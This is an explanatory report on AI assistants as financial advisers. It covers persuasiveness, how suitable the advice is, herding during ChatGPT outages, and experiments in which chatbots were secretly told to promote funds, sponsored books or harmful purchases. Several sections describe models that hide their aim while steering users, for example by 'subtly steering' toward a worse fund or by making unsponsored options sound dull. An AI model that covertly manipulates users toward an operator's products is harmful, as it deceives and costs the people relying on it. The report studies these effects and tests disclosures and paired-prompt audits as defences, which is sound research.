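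Mezzi's users also differ from the typical person who asks a chatbot about money. They chose to link their accounts to a wealth platform, and its assistant could see what they owned. Someone using ChatGPT gets advice based on whatever she remembers to type, and may trust it more or less than advice from a financial service.

In *7万次对话实证研究* (2026), by the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press (财联社), Baldinger warns that her paper is mainly about how persuasive these models are, rather than whether their influence is good. She adds that a different model or provider could lead to worse results for investors. The Mezzi records cannot show how many users would have bought a fund that the operator promoted against their interests, because the extra recommendations were mostly for low-cost, diversified funds.

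### Personalised answers and compliance

The assistant's answers often referred to the user's own holdings, and the more an answer did this, the more likely users were to act on it. Gupta describes chains of reasoning that start from the individual stocks a person owns and explain why an index fund would suit her better. Other personal details, such as facts about the user's life or preferences, had no detectable effect. Newer models make more use of the portfolio data because they can handle longer inputs.

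This link may not be causal. A person who asks what to do about her four technology stocks will get an answer about those stocks, and she is probably closer to trading than someone who asks how bonds work. Mezzi could test whether personalisation itself persuades people by withholding the portfolio data from a random selection of answers and comparing what users bought.

In the 2009 German brokerage experiment, most customers who accepted the offer of advice did not follow it, even though it was based on their own portfolios. This counts against Gupta's suggestion that earlier financial advice had little effect because people saw it as generic.

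Other differences may matter more. The German customers were responding to an offer and had to place many trades to follow the advice, while Mezzi's users had asked a question, could follow the answer with one purchase, and could ask the assistant to explain it. The two rates also measure different things. Buying one recommended fund counts as following an answer at Mezzi, but it would have been a small part of following the German advice.

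If portfolio data makes advice more persuasive, the data is valuable to anyone who wants to influence investors. Gupta expects AI companies and the firms that build services on their models to compete for it.

### What assistants recommend over a lifetime

Persuasive advice can still be bad, so other researchers have tested its content. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances to a language model and request advice on spending and investing. Most people used non-technical language. Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, gives the example of someone who wanted to know where to invest $50 to start and $25 a month after that.

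The researchers then simulated people from age 22 to 89. For each simulated year, they took a prompt written by a survey respondent of similar age, income and job status, filled in the simulated person's figures and sent it to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. A second query turned the written answer into amounts to spend, save and put in each type of asset. The simulated person followed the advice, and wages and markets changed at random. The process was repeated for the next year in a new conversation, without the text of the earlier one.

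The advice would have moved most respondents closer to what economic theory recommends. Virtually everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. Almost everyone held equities, mostly through diversified funds, and the equity share fell with age after 45. In a March 2026 version, Choukhmane and colleagues report that individual stocks, gold and cryptocurrency each received only a few per cent of the money. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

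The model's advice was weaker when circumstances changed. People following it would have cut their spending too sharply after a job loss, even when they had savings to draw on, and spent too little in retirement. The advice often relied on round numbers and fixed rules. It also let portfolios drift with the market, whereas many robo-advisors rebalance them automatically.

To see how much of this came from the questions, the researchers wrote a detailed "academic" prompt that described the person's finances and referred to life-cycle planning. The prompt improved the spending advice and reduced reliance on simple rules, but did not lead to more rebalancing.

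Users' own wording affected the advice too. The model recommended a higher equity share in response to men's prompts than to women's. To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues took prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and added a label at random, such as a statement that the writer was a man. About two-thirds of the gap in diversified shares came from differences in what men and women wrote. The other third appeared when only the label differed. Race labels made essentially no difference.

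Following the advice given to women would leave them with about $50,000, or 4%, less at age 60. The women in the simulation also took less risk, so having less wealth is not necessarily a worse result. But a woman who wrote the same prompt as a man and wanted the same risk could not tell that her gender had changed the answer. In Vereckey's article, Choukhmane says the model might be making a reasonable inference about women's circumstances or repeating a bias from its training data, and that ideally any such inference would be explicit.

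People who had never used AI for financial guidance wrote prompts that led the model to recommend saving less, and in the simulation they had almost $100,000, or 6%, less at 60 than experienced users. All of these lifetime figures are for people who follow every recommendation every year. At Mezzi, users acted on about a third of the recommendations to buy, so the real effects would probably be smaller.

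### Whether the advice fits the person

Advice that is good on average can still be unsuitable for an individual's goals, finances and tolerance for loss. *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (Fieberg and colleagues, 2025) is one of a group of studies that test models on invented investors, which lets researchers change one characteristic at a time. According to Choukhmane and colleagues, researchers use these studies to test whether models can infer an investor's preferences and tailor a portfolio to them, and have also found biases, sensitivity to demographic details, and answers that vary by chance.

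A suitable recommendation has to reflect the investor's risk preferences. In research by Rumpf and others that Choukhmane and colleagues summarise, language models responded far more to an investor's stated risk preferences than people and professional advisers did. But their recommendations also varied a good deal at random, which is a practical problem for suitability because an investor who asks twice may get two different portfolios. A rule-based robo-advisor gives the same answer to the same inputs.

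Invented profiles probably make the models look better than they would in ordinary use, because a profile that states a person's age, income and attitude to risk gives a model more information than a one-line question about where to put $50.

Advice can also be unsuitable because it is too cautious. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* reports on a comparison of AI and human portfolio recommendations. Most of the AI tools gave up long-term growth for little extra protection. But if the human adviser charged more than 1.03% a year, even the most conservative AI recommendation left the investor with more money at the end.

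### Asking for advice and asking for stocks

Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, found that assistants recommended almost the opposite of a sensible portfolio. They collected stock recommendations from several language models every day in real time, so the models could not have learned from their training data how the stocks would later perform.

The recommended portfolios were undiversified. They favoured large companies, stocks that had recently done well, and companies whose share prices were high relative to the accounting value of their assets. The amount of media attention a company received mattered most. The portfolios did not earn significantly more than would be expected from stocks with similar characteristics, whether the researchers held them or traded actively. An investor who followed the advice would therefore have taken the extra risk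 of a concentrated portfolio without a clear reward.

The most likely reason for the conflict with the other studies is that Carlin and colleagues asked for stocks. A model that answers such a request has to name some, and the companies covered most in its training data are an easy choice. When people ask how to invest their savings, the model can suggest a fund instead.

The other studies provide some support for this. The 90% preference for funds at Mezzi applied to conversations in which the user had not named a stock. In the simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, the model recommended different amounts of individual stocks and cryptocurrency to men and women entirely because of differences in what they had written. Men were more likely to use words such as "crypto", "growth" and "strategy".

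But the studies also used different models at different times, and only Mezzi's assistant had access to the user's portfolio. A direct test would give one model the same investor's details many times and change only whether the request was for how to invest the money or which stocks to buy.

If wording is the main cause, people who are excited about a few stocks may get the least help with diversification, because they will ask about those stocks. At Mezzi, however, the least diversified investors improved the most, possibly because an assistant with access to the whole portfolio can point out concentrated risk even when asked about a single company.

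### Entering the market and confirming a belief

Chat assistants may also affect whether people invest at all. *The Double-Edged Mind*, a working paper from SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, reports an online experiment in which 374 people made investment decisions with money at stake. Some could consult a chat assistant, some could use a keyword search engine, and the rest had no additional source of information.

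People with the assistant were more likely to enter the stock market, and to stay in it, than people in either of the other groups. The comparison with the search engine group is more informative because a search engine can find the same basic facts about investing. The difference suggests that having a system combine those facts into an answer helps. People with the assistant also seemed to find investing less difficult and felt more confident about their choices.

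More confidence is useful only if people have understood something. If Croom is right that investors mistake an AI tool's abilities for their own, we would see the same rise in confidence without any gain in judgment.

The researchers found a clearer danger when they gave participants a belief to start with. People with access to the assistant could use it to confirm and strengthen that belief, even though the assistant was not biased. For example, someone who thinks electric car makers are about to boom can ask for the best reasons to buy their shares and will get a fluent list. With a search engine, she would have to work harder to find those reasons and might see some contrary headlines.

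This seems to contradict the finding that Mezzi's assistant kept recommending funds to people who had not asked for them, but the two results may describe different users. An investor without a firm view gets conventional advice from the assistant, while one who wants agreement can word her questions to get it. Mezzi's records also average over all users, so fund purchases could rise overall even if some users talked themselves into worse investments.

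### Many people with the same adviser

According to Gupta, 54% of the assistant's recommendations at Mezzi were for VTI, Vanguard's fund covering the whole US stock market. VTI holds only about 16% of the assets in its category. Gupta thinks the models may have picked up the preference from Reddit, where admirers of Vanguard's founder, John Bogle, have a large community. A model's tendency to give everyone much the same answer is called mode collapse.

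Recommending one broad fund to everybody is much less dangerous than recommending one fashionable stock. Someone who buys VTI spreads her money over thousands of companies, roughly in proportion to their size, so even heavy buying does little to favour one company over another. But VTI holds no foreign shares, which Vanguard's own robo-advisor includes in its clients' portfolios. Thousands of people who follow the same recommendation could be missing foreign shares without noticing.

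The danger is greater when people use assistants to trade individual stocks. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) studied ChatGPT outages for signs that the assistant makes small investors trade alike. ChatGPT had 21 full outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024, lasting from 16 minutes to six and a half hours. For 2,340 stocks, the study compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

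| Outcome | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Small investors' trading volume | −5.6% |
| Small investors' number of trades | −6.3% |
| Effective spread (a cost of trading) | −4.4% |
| Price impact of trades | −15% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility shared by an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility shared by the whole market | −27.5% |

Stocks also moved together less while ChatGPT was down. The strongest pattern shared by stock returns explained 11.4% of their variation during outages, compared with 17.0% at other times. In He's interpretation, ChatGPT gives many investors the same view at the same moment, so mistakes that would otherwise cancel out push prices in one direction and create risk that diversification cannot remove.

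The drop in trading is fairly good evidence that small investors were using ChatGPT to decide on trades. OpenAI reported causes for 11 of the outages, none of them related to financial markets. Leaving out the outages that coincided with major economic announcements barely changed the estimate. As a check, rerunning the analysis with each outage dated a day earlier showed no statistically significant fall, though the result for the number of trades came close to the loosest commonly used threshold.

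The effects on the market as a whole are harder to believe. Small investors make up only part of the market, and it is not obvious how a 5.6% fall in their trading could remove more than a quarter of market-wide volatility. The outages may have happened to fall on calmer days than the ones before them. The study has about 1.6 million observations, but for movements that affect all stocks at once, the effective sample size is closer to 21.

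Investors may trade alike because they share good information or because they make the same mistakes, so He checked whether price movements lasted. After heavy selling by small investors, prices tended to fall and then recover within three to five days, which suggests overreaction. This pattern was weaker during outages. There was no similar reversal after heavy buying, and many of the estimates for selling are only weakly significant. The data contain no prompts or individual accounts, so they cannot link any particular trade to a ChatGPT answer.

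Other researchers found that the answers were useful. According to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025), soon after ChatGPT's release, small investors' trades began to match its reading of company information, and the match almost disappeared during outages. In that study, ChatGPT predicted later stock returns better than a specialised tool that many institutions use.

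*How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) also linked AI use to better-informed trading. The study drew on more than 1.7 million stock questions from one of China's largest AI platforms, according to HEC Paris. Like the outage study, it associated AI use with higher trading costs. Costs can rise without herding, because dealers charge more when they suspect that the other trader knows something they don't.

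An assistant can diversify each person's portfolio while making people more like one another. When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, Italian investors' holdings became more correlated and their portfolios more volatile, according to work by Even-Tov and colleagues that He summarises. Losing the assistant made these investors less diversified, which fits the Mezzi results. The ban did not measurably change their risk-adjusted returns.

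The most important feature of the shared advice is which investments it favours, and companies have a strong reason to care about that. Choukhmane and colleagues found Vanguard's products in 6% of the answers they collected and those of its competitor iShares in 3.4%, although fewer than 0.4% of the prompts mentioned either firm. De Silva told Stanford GSB that such recommendations are reasonable, but that the models' designers may have an incentive to get people to buy certain products. Fund companies could also influence the advice without the designers' help. Choukhmane, quoted by 财联社, expects that within a few years many of them may try to get their own material into the text that models learn from.

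## What happens when a chatbot is told to promote a product

When researchers secretly instructed a chat assistant to promote one of two funds, most people who consulted it bought that fund, even when the fund was certain to leave them with less money. In other experiments from 2025 and 2026, similar instructions moved people toward sponsored books and bad purchases. The effects were large, but the participants had little or no money at stake. At Mezzi, where people were investing their own savings, a new system prompt shifted purchases by about 8 percentage points, mostly toward sensible funds.

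### Two funds that track the same index

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment run in April and May 2026 with 3,700 participants. 2,300 were investors, and the rest played advisers or banks. Investors received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods. They first decided how much to put into an index fund every period, from 15 to 100 units, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each period, the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%.

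Investors saw the exact fees of the two fund providers only after they had fixed this amount. Provider A charged an order commission of 2 units on every contribution and took a management fee of 9% of the fund's final value. Provider B charged 6 units and took 3%. What a contribution leaves after fees, before any growth in the index, is

**(contribution − order commission) × (1 − management fee)**

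| Contribution | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.13 | (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.83 |
| 100 | (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18 | (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18 |

Provider A is therefore better for someone who contributes 45 units, and provider B for someone who contributes 100. Provider B becomes the better choice between 66 and 67 units. Both funds track the same index, so its movements multiply both results by the same factor. The worse fund is therefore a dominated option, meaning it is the wrong choice whatever the investor's attitude to risk.

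Lambrecht and colleagues also offered participants a dominated asset, but the algorithm always advised against it. Greubel and colleagues tested the effect of advice that favours the worse choice.

Their chatbot used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. For each investor, the researchers randomly chose which provider the chatbot would promote. In the system prompt, they told it to answer in no more than three short sentences, to "subtly steer" anyone who seemed undecided or asked for a recommendation, and never to mention that it was committed to one provider. They didn't give it any arguments to use. The model could give good advice. When the researchers asked it a neutral question, it picked the better provider in 99% of 1,000 test cases.

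### What the investors chose

The first group of investors had no adviser, and the second used the chatbot, which was described neutrally. The third used the same chatbot, presented as their bank's, and knew that another participant, who represented the bank, would get a bonus that depended on their choice. In the fourth group, each investor chatted with a lay adviser, also a participant, who earned £2.50 if the investor picked the provider the researchers had assigned to the adviser. The fifth group was smaller and had advisers who said they worked as financial advisers.

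| Source of advice | Chose correctly when it promoted the better fund | Chose correctly when it promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 35% |
| Paid lay adviser | 80% | 49% |
| Professional adviser | 82% | 38% |

Without advice, 64% of investors chose correctly. The neutral chatbot raised this by about 24 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29 when it promoted the worse one. If it had promoted each fund half the time, about 61% would have chosen correctly, slightly fewer than without advice. In this task, investors would have benefited from the chatbot on average only if it promoted the better fund in more than about 55% of conversations.

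The neutral chatbot hid its aim, so by the definition used earlier it manipulated investors even when it helped them. It could do this without lying. To sell provider A to someone contributing 100 units, it could point out that A's order commission was a third of B's and say little about the management fee. Schwab also hid its reason for holding cash in its portfolios, but a chatbot can keep arguing for a product when a client has doubts.

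Investors hardly noticed the difference in quality. On a five-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot's advice at 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Their satisfaction with lay advisers' advice averaged 3.55 across both funds.

The comparison between promoting the better and the worse fund is the most reliable part of the study, because investors were randomly assigned to one or the other. The comparison between chatbots and people is less reliable, because Greubel and colleagues ran the groups on different days and the participants differed. For example, 38% of those without advice came from Africa, compared with 16% of those with lay advisers. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the results, but the researchers could not adjust for differences they did not measure.

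### Why the bank's disclosure did not help

A chatbot from a bank with a financial interest influenced investors about as much as a neutral one, although Greubel and colleagues had expected investors to discount its advice. When the bank's chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of investors who chose correctly was 0.8 percentage points higher than with the neutral chatbot. The margin of error is about 8 points either way, so disclosing the bank's interest could have given some protection, but not nearly enough to undo a 29-point effect.

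The disclosure was also vague, since investors knew that the bank could gain from their choice but not how much or from which provider. They had reason to be suspicious but didn't know how to respond. The chatbot promoted the better fund about half the time, so an investor who always did the opposite of its recommendation would have made about as many mistakes as one who always followed it.

The bank's chatbot also differed from the neutral one in two ways, since investors learned both who provided it and that the provider had an interest. Some may have trusted a bank's tool more, which could have offset the suspicion that the disclosure caused. Testing the disclosure by itself would require comparing this chatbot with a bank's chatbot that had no disclosure. A more specific warning may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's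 intention to persuade made it less persuasive about British policies.

### Professional advisers and investors who chose well alone

Professional advisers came closer than lay advisers to matching the chatbots. They were about 10 percentage points better than lay advisers at selling the worse fund, but only 2 points better at selling the good one. The first difference had weak statistical support, and the second had none.

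Only 200 investors had a professional adviser, about 100 for each direction of advice. The share of investors led to the better fund was 6 percentage points lower with these advisers than with the two chatbots combined, and the share led to the worse fund was 4 points lower. The first difference is only weakly significant and the second is not significant. The experiment therefore shows that the chatbots were more persuasive than paid amateurs, but it doesn't clearly show that they were more persuasive than professionals. The advisers were also typing to strangers about invented products, without the long relationships that normally help advisers sell.

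A chatbot could mislead even people who would probably have chosen well without it. Provider B was the better choice for investors who contributed at least 67 units, and 88% of them chose it without advice. That share fell to about 48% when either chatbot promoted provider A, and to about 71% when a lay adviser did.

Among investors who contributed less, by contrast, only 28% chose the better fund without advice. A chatbot that promoted that fund raised the share to 74% in the neutral version and 86% in the bank's version.

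The 88% probably overstates how well the first group understood the fees. Most people without advice chose provider B whether or not it suited them, including 72% of those who contributed less. Greubel and colleagues suggest that people may look for the lowest management fee because it resembles the annual percentage that real funds charge. That habit leads to the right choice for large contributions but not for small ones. The chatbot may therefore have talked many investors out of a rule of thumb, which should be easier than talking them out of a sound calculation.

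Financial knowledge gave a little protection. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, each additional correct answer on a four-question financial literacy test was associated with a 5-percentage-point higher chance of choosing correctly. But investors already averaged 3.5 out of 4, so teaching the basics covered by the test would not have helped many of them.

### Why the chatbot was more persuasive than people

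Greubel and colleagues searched the transcripts for an explanation of the chatbots' greater success and found only weak evidence. Investors sent about as many messages to human advisers as to chatbots, most often just one. The chatbots mentioned fees in 91% of conversations and the human advisers in 81%, and the chatbots wrote longer, more analytical messages. None of these differences explained why the chatbots were more successful.

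The researchers then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, from 1 to 9, without telling it whether the adviser was human. The chatbots averaged 6.2 and the human advisers 4.7. Adjusting for this score shrank the gap in success between them from 12 percentage points to 2, or to 6 when the analysis also included measures of language.

This is close to saying that the chatbots persuaded more people because they were more persuasive. The score does not show what made the advice work. The same model also wrote the chatbots' advice and graded it, so it may have rated its own style more highly. Ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by a different company, gave similar results, which makes this less of a concern but does not show which features of the advice affected the ratings.

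*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, champion debaters and other people in 18,978 conversations. The best explanation for the AI systems' advantage was the speed and quantity of information they provided. After coaching, the expert humans could match an AI system only when the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths. Quantity is less likely to explain the result of the fund experiment, because the chatbot had to keep each answer to three short sentences.

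Knowing that an adviser is an AI might also make people more compliant. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. The topics were matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening.

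This could explain part of the chatbots' advantage over human advisers, but most investors sent so few messages that they hardly argued with either. Researchers could measure how much the label matters by giving investors identical advice and changing only whether they think it comes from an AI.

### A mistake that cost a few pence

Choosing the worse fund cost investors very little. The index grew by an average of 18% per period, and 400 units were worth £1, so the mistake cost an average of about 4 pence for someone who contributed 45 units and about 6 pence for someone who contributed 100. Participants earned an average of £4.46 in total. The human advisers stood to gain £2.50, so they had far more reason to care about the choice than the investors did.

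An investor stood to lose only a few pence by choosing the worse provider, so it was reasonable to accept the chatbot's recommendation without checking it. An investor could have checked it by dividing each provider's order commission by her contribution and adding the management fee. For a contribution of 100 units, this gives 11% for provider A and 9% for provider B, and the provider with the lower total is the better choice at every contribution the experiment allowed.

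People with real savings at stake might check the fees, ask someone else or wait a day before deciding. The task was also unfamiliar, and the investors had no experience with either provider. For these reasons, the chatbot probably influenced them more than it would influence a careful investor choosing between funds she already knows.

However, real fees can be harder to compare, and people sometimes overlook them even when the stakes are large. Small yearly costs add up, as in the Schwab example, yet many investors still pay more than they need to for funds that track the same index.

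### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a more familiar purchase, a book. In January and February 2026, 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The software randomly selected a fifth of the displayed books to be "sponsored", so someone who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

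Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others used a chat assistant built on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One version of the assistant also showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The other three versions had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
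|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22% | 3% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 27% | 4% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61% | 18% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 41% | 10% |

Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. The detection score is the average across all participants.

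Moving from a search page to a chat did not by itself clearly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. That share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade, and the five models did not differ significantly. This suggests that any company using a leading model could get a similar result by adding a short instruction.

Only 22% of people noticed any bias when the assistant was openly enthusiastic about the sponsored books. When it was instructed to hide its intentions, 15% noticed, but it sold fewer sponsored books because it toned down its usual methods. It still sold almost twice as many as the search page.

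The assistant promoted sponsored books largely by making the other books sound dull. In the version with open persuasion, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Caveats and warnings were 55 percentage points more common in descriptions of the other books, and perfunctory descriptions were 42 points more common. Both features were strongly linked to people choosing a sponsored book, though the experiment did not vary them separately. Claims that contradicted the catalogue were rare.

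This kind of steering is hard for a customer to spot because every sentence the chatbot writes can be true. An investor might check a claim that a fund has low fees, but she is unlikely to notice that the chatbot wrote a paragraph about that fund and only a few words about a cheaper one.

### What the "Sponsored" label changed

In one version, participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and each of those products carried a "Sponsored" label. The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower than without the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. A rough margin of error runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so the labels may have helped somewhat. Salvi and colleagues also collected the data for the two versions about three weeks apart, so participants were not randomly assigned to see the labels.

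Even with the labels, people's average detection score was only 35%. The researchers think people may have read a label as a fact about the book without connecting it to how the assistant described the book. The labels didn't change the assistant's behavior either. It still praised sponsored books, gave the others short, flat descriptions, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

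The software picked the sponsored titles at random, so a sponsored book was not necessarily a bad choice. To see whether people valued the book they had chosen, the researchers offered them $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistant had genuinely convinced people.

But more than 60% of participants gave up their book for $1, although the books in the catalogue cost an average of $7.40. Most people evidently did not care much which book they got, and people who are nearly indifferent are easy to steer. The persuaded customers kept their book at the same rate as the others, which shows that they were no less attached to their choices, but neither group was very attached.

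When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three versions with persuasion, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall on the search page was about 1 point and could have been due to chance. Some customers therefore object to the influence once they know about it, but most do not object enough to take the dollar.

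### Simple instructions worked about as well as psychological tactics

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. In the financial task, 3,309 people divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. They then either chatted with the model, which promoted one of the funds, or read cards with arguments for one. Afterwards they divided the money again.

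Some people chatted with a version that was told to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. Others chatted with a version that was given the hidden goal but no tactics, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched most of their money to the promoted fund, after starting with most in the other | 35% | 62% | 65% |
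| Moved much more money into a promoted fund they already favoured | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Staked some of a small real bonus on their final choice | 52% | 60% | 62% |

The tactics made a statistically clear difference only in the second row. A hidden goal alone produced most of the effect, even though the model had instructions to be honest. Anyone checking an operator's system prompt may therefore find no mention of manipulation in a prompt that steers people effectively.

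The cards were also one-sided, so the table shows how much more persuasive a conversation was than biased reading material, but not the model's full influence compared with no advice. It also doesn't show that people were worse off, because either fund could suit someone, depending on their attitude to risk. The bonus measured how willing people were to back their final choice, whichever fund they preferred. A conversation may have made them more confident partly by helping them understand the task.

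*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that elaborate tactics were unnecessary. Its 233 participants considered imaginary decisions, either financial or emotional. The financial decisions were purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and each had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful options included a product that did not exist and one that locked the buyer into a subscription.

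People shifted toward a harmful option in 61% of the financial cases after talking to an assistant with a hidden goal. The figure was 60% when the researchers also gave the assistant established psychological tactics, and 28% when they instructed it to help the user. These figures come from the paper's detailed results, but its abstract gives 62% for the hidden goal and 36% for the helpful assistant, a difference of about 26 percentage points instead of 33.

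About 87% of people who made financial decisions with the first manipulative assistant still called it helpful, and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. With the second, 79% called it helpful and 29% mentioned such signs. The tactics therefore seem to have made people more suspicious of the assistant without making it more effective, although each group had only about 40 people.

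More than a quarter of cases went the wrong way even with a helpful assistant, which suggests that some people found the choices confusing or had no firm preferences. No money was at stake. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that the journal PNAS published a version of the study in September 2026, with an effect of up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios.

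### When people have not asked for advice

In all these experiments, people consulted a chatbot about the decision it was trying to influence. Covert influence seems to be much weaker when a chatbot has to wait for its subject to come up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

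Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The researchers conclude that experiments built around persuasive conversations probably overstate AI's danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force users to have such a conversation.

The covert chatbot probably had few chances to promote its assigned economic policy, because people do not often bring up a specific policy while getting help with other things. They may also have had firmer views about the policy than Greubel's investors had about two invented funds. The experiment therefore does not show that hiding an aim makes persuasion fail. Salvi's assistant also hid its aim, and it had a large effect on people who were already looking for a book.

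This suggests that the danger of a chatbot promoting financial products depends on what the user is doing. A chatbot that mentions its owner's fund during conversations about holidays or homework may sell very little of it. But a customer who asks her bank's assistant where to put her savings is probably about to act, which is much closer to the situation in the fund experiment.

A brokerage could measure this influence on customers investing their real savings, with little risk to them. It could pick two funds that track the same index and charge equally low fees, choose at random which one its assistant recommends to each customer who asks, and compare what the customers buy.

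## Which protections reduce steering

Telling people that a chatbot is an AI barely weakens its influence. In a 2026 experiment, telling them which belief the chatbot was promoting cut its influence by half. Audits can find hidden instructions that customers rarely notice, and customers can sometimes override those instructions by telling the assistant how to choose. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be told a chatbot is an AI, but it does not require a general notice of what the operator wants the chatbot to promote.

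### A warning about the chatbot's aim

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested these notices on 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July 2026. Each person talked with a chatbot built on GPT-5.6 Terra that argued for a position on one of 60 policy issues. The researchers instructed it to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. The chatbot was the same for everyone, and only the notice varied.

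| Notice | What people saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | A plain chat window | 12.6 points |
| AI identity | A card and a banner identifying the chatbot as an AI | 13.1 points |
| Persuasive intent | The same card, plus the chatbot's goal, method and instructions | 6.3 points |

The intent card read, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." It named the position the chatbot would argue for, warned that the chatbot would not admit its aim, and quoted the chatbot's instructions. A banner repeated the main warning throughout the chat.

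After adjustment for people's starting views, the identity notice made no difference, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way. People noticed it, since 98% remembered it afterward, but almost everyone who saw no notice also knew they were talking to an AI, so the notice provided little new information. The intent notice did provide new information. People who saw it silently argued more with the chatbot and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they did not cut it short.

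This may explain why disclosing the bank's interest failed in the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, since the notice did not name the fund the bank wanted to sell. Investors would have known whose fees to check if the notice had said that the chatbot had instructions to sell provider A's fund.

Naming the product may not be enough, though. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels had no statistically clear effect on what people chose. The intent notice also disclosed the chatbot's method and its instruction to hide its goal, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot tell which part mattered. People may also find it easier to resist arguments about politics, where they already have opinions, than about two unfamiliar funds.

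A warning can also weaken good advice. If an intent notice halved the neutral chatbot's effect in the fund experiment, the share of investors choosing correctly would rise from 34% to about 49% when the chatbot promoted the worse fund, but fall from 87% to about 76% when it promoted the better one. The notice would help most where the provider earns more from the worse product.

People may start to ignore disclosure notices after seeing many of them. An operator could also describe its instructions falsely, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

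### Asking the same question with and without the instructions

A paired-prompt audit measures the operator's influence without relying on customers to notice it. The auditor writes a set of customer questions and sends each one to the same model twice, in separate conversations, once with the operator's system prompt and once without it. The effect of the instructions is

**share of answers recommending the product with the instructions − share without them**

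For example, a model might recommend a bank's fund in 300 of 1,000 answers without the bank's instructions and in 600 with them, an effect of 30 percentage points. To tell whether the instructions also make the advice worse, the auditor needs questions with a known best answer, such as the choice of provider in the fund experiment.

Counting every changed recommendation would exaggerate the effect, because models vary their answers by chance. If a model picks the bank's fund at random 30% of the time, two runs with identical instructions will disagree on 42% of questions. The auditor should therefore subtract switches away from the bank's fund from switches to it. If 350 answers switch to the fund and 50 switch away, the net change is again 300.

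*Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) uses the same principle to test how seven models' recommendations change when only a client's answer about risk tolerance changes. The test uses answers that real people gave on different occasions. The researchers released their code and all 77,014 replies so that a regulator could run the test on any adviser. They did not measure whether clients were worse off.

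An audit's results can depend heavily on which invented customers it uses. In *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a system prompt suggesting that they favour certain airlines, then had a customer ask for a flight. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poorer, so an audit that used only poorer customers would have understated the problem.

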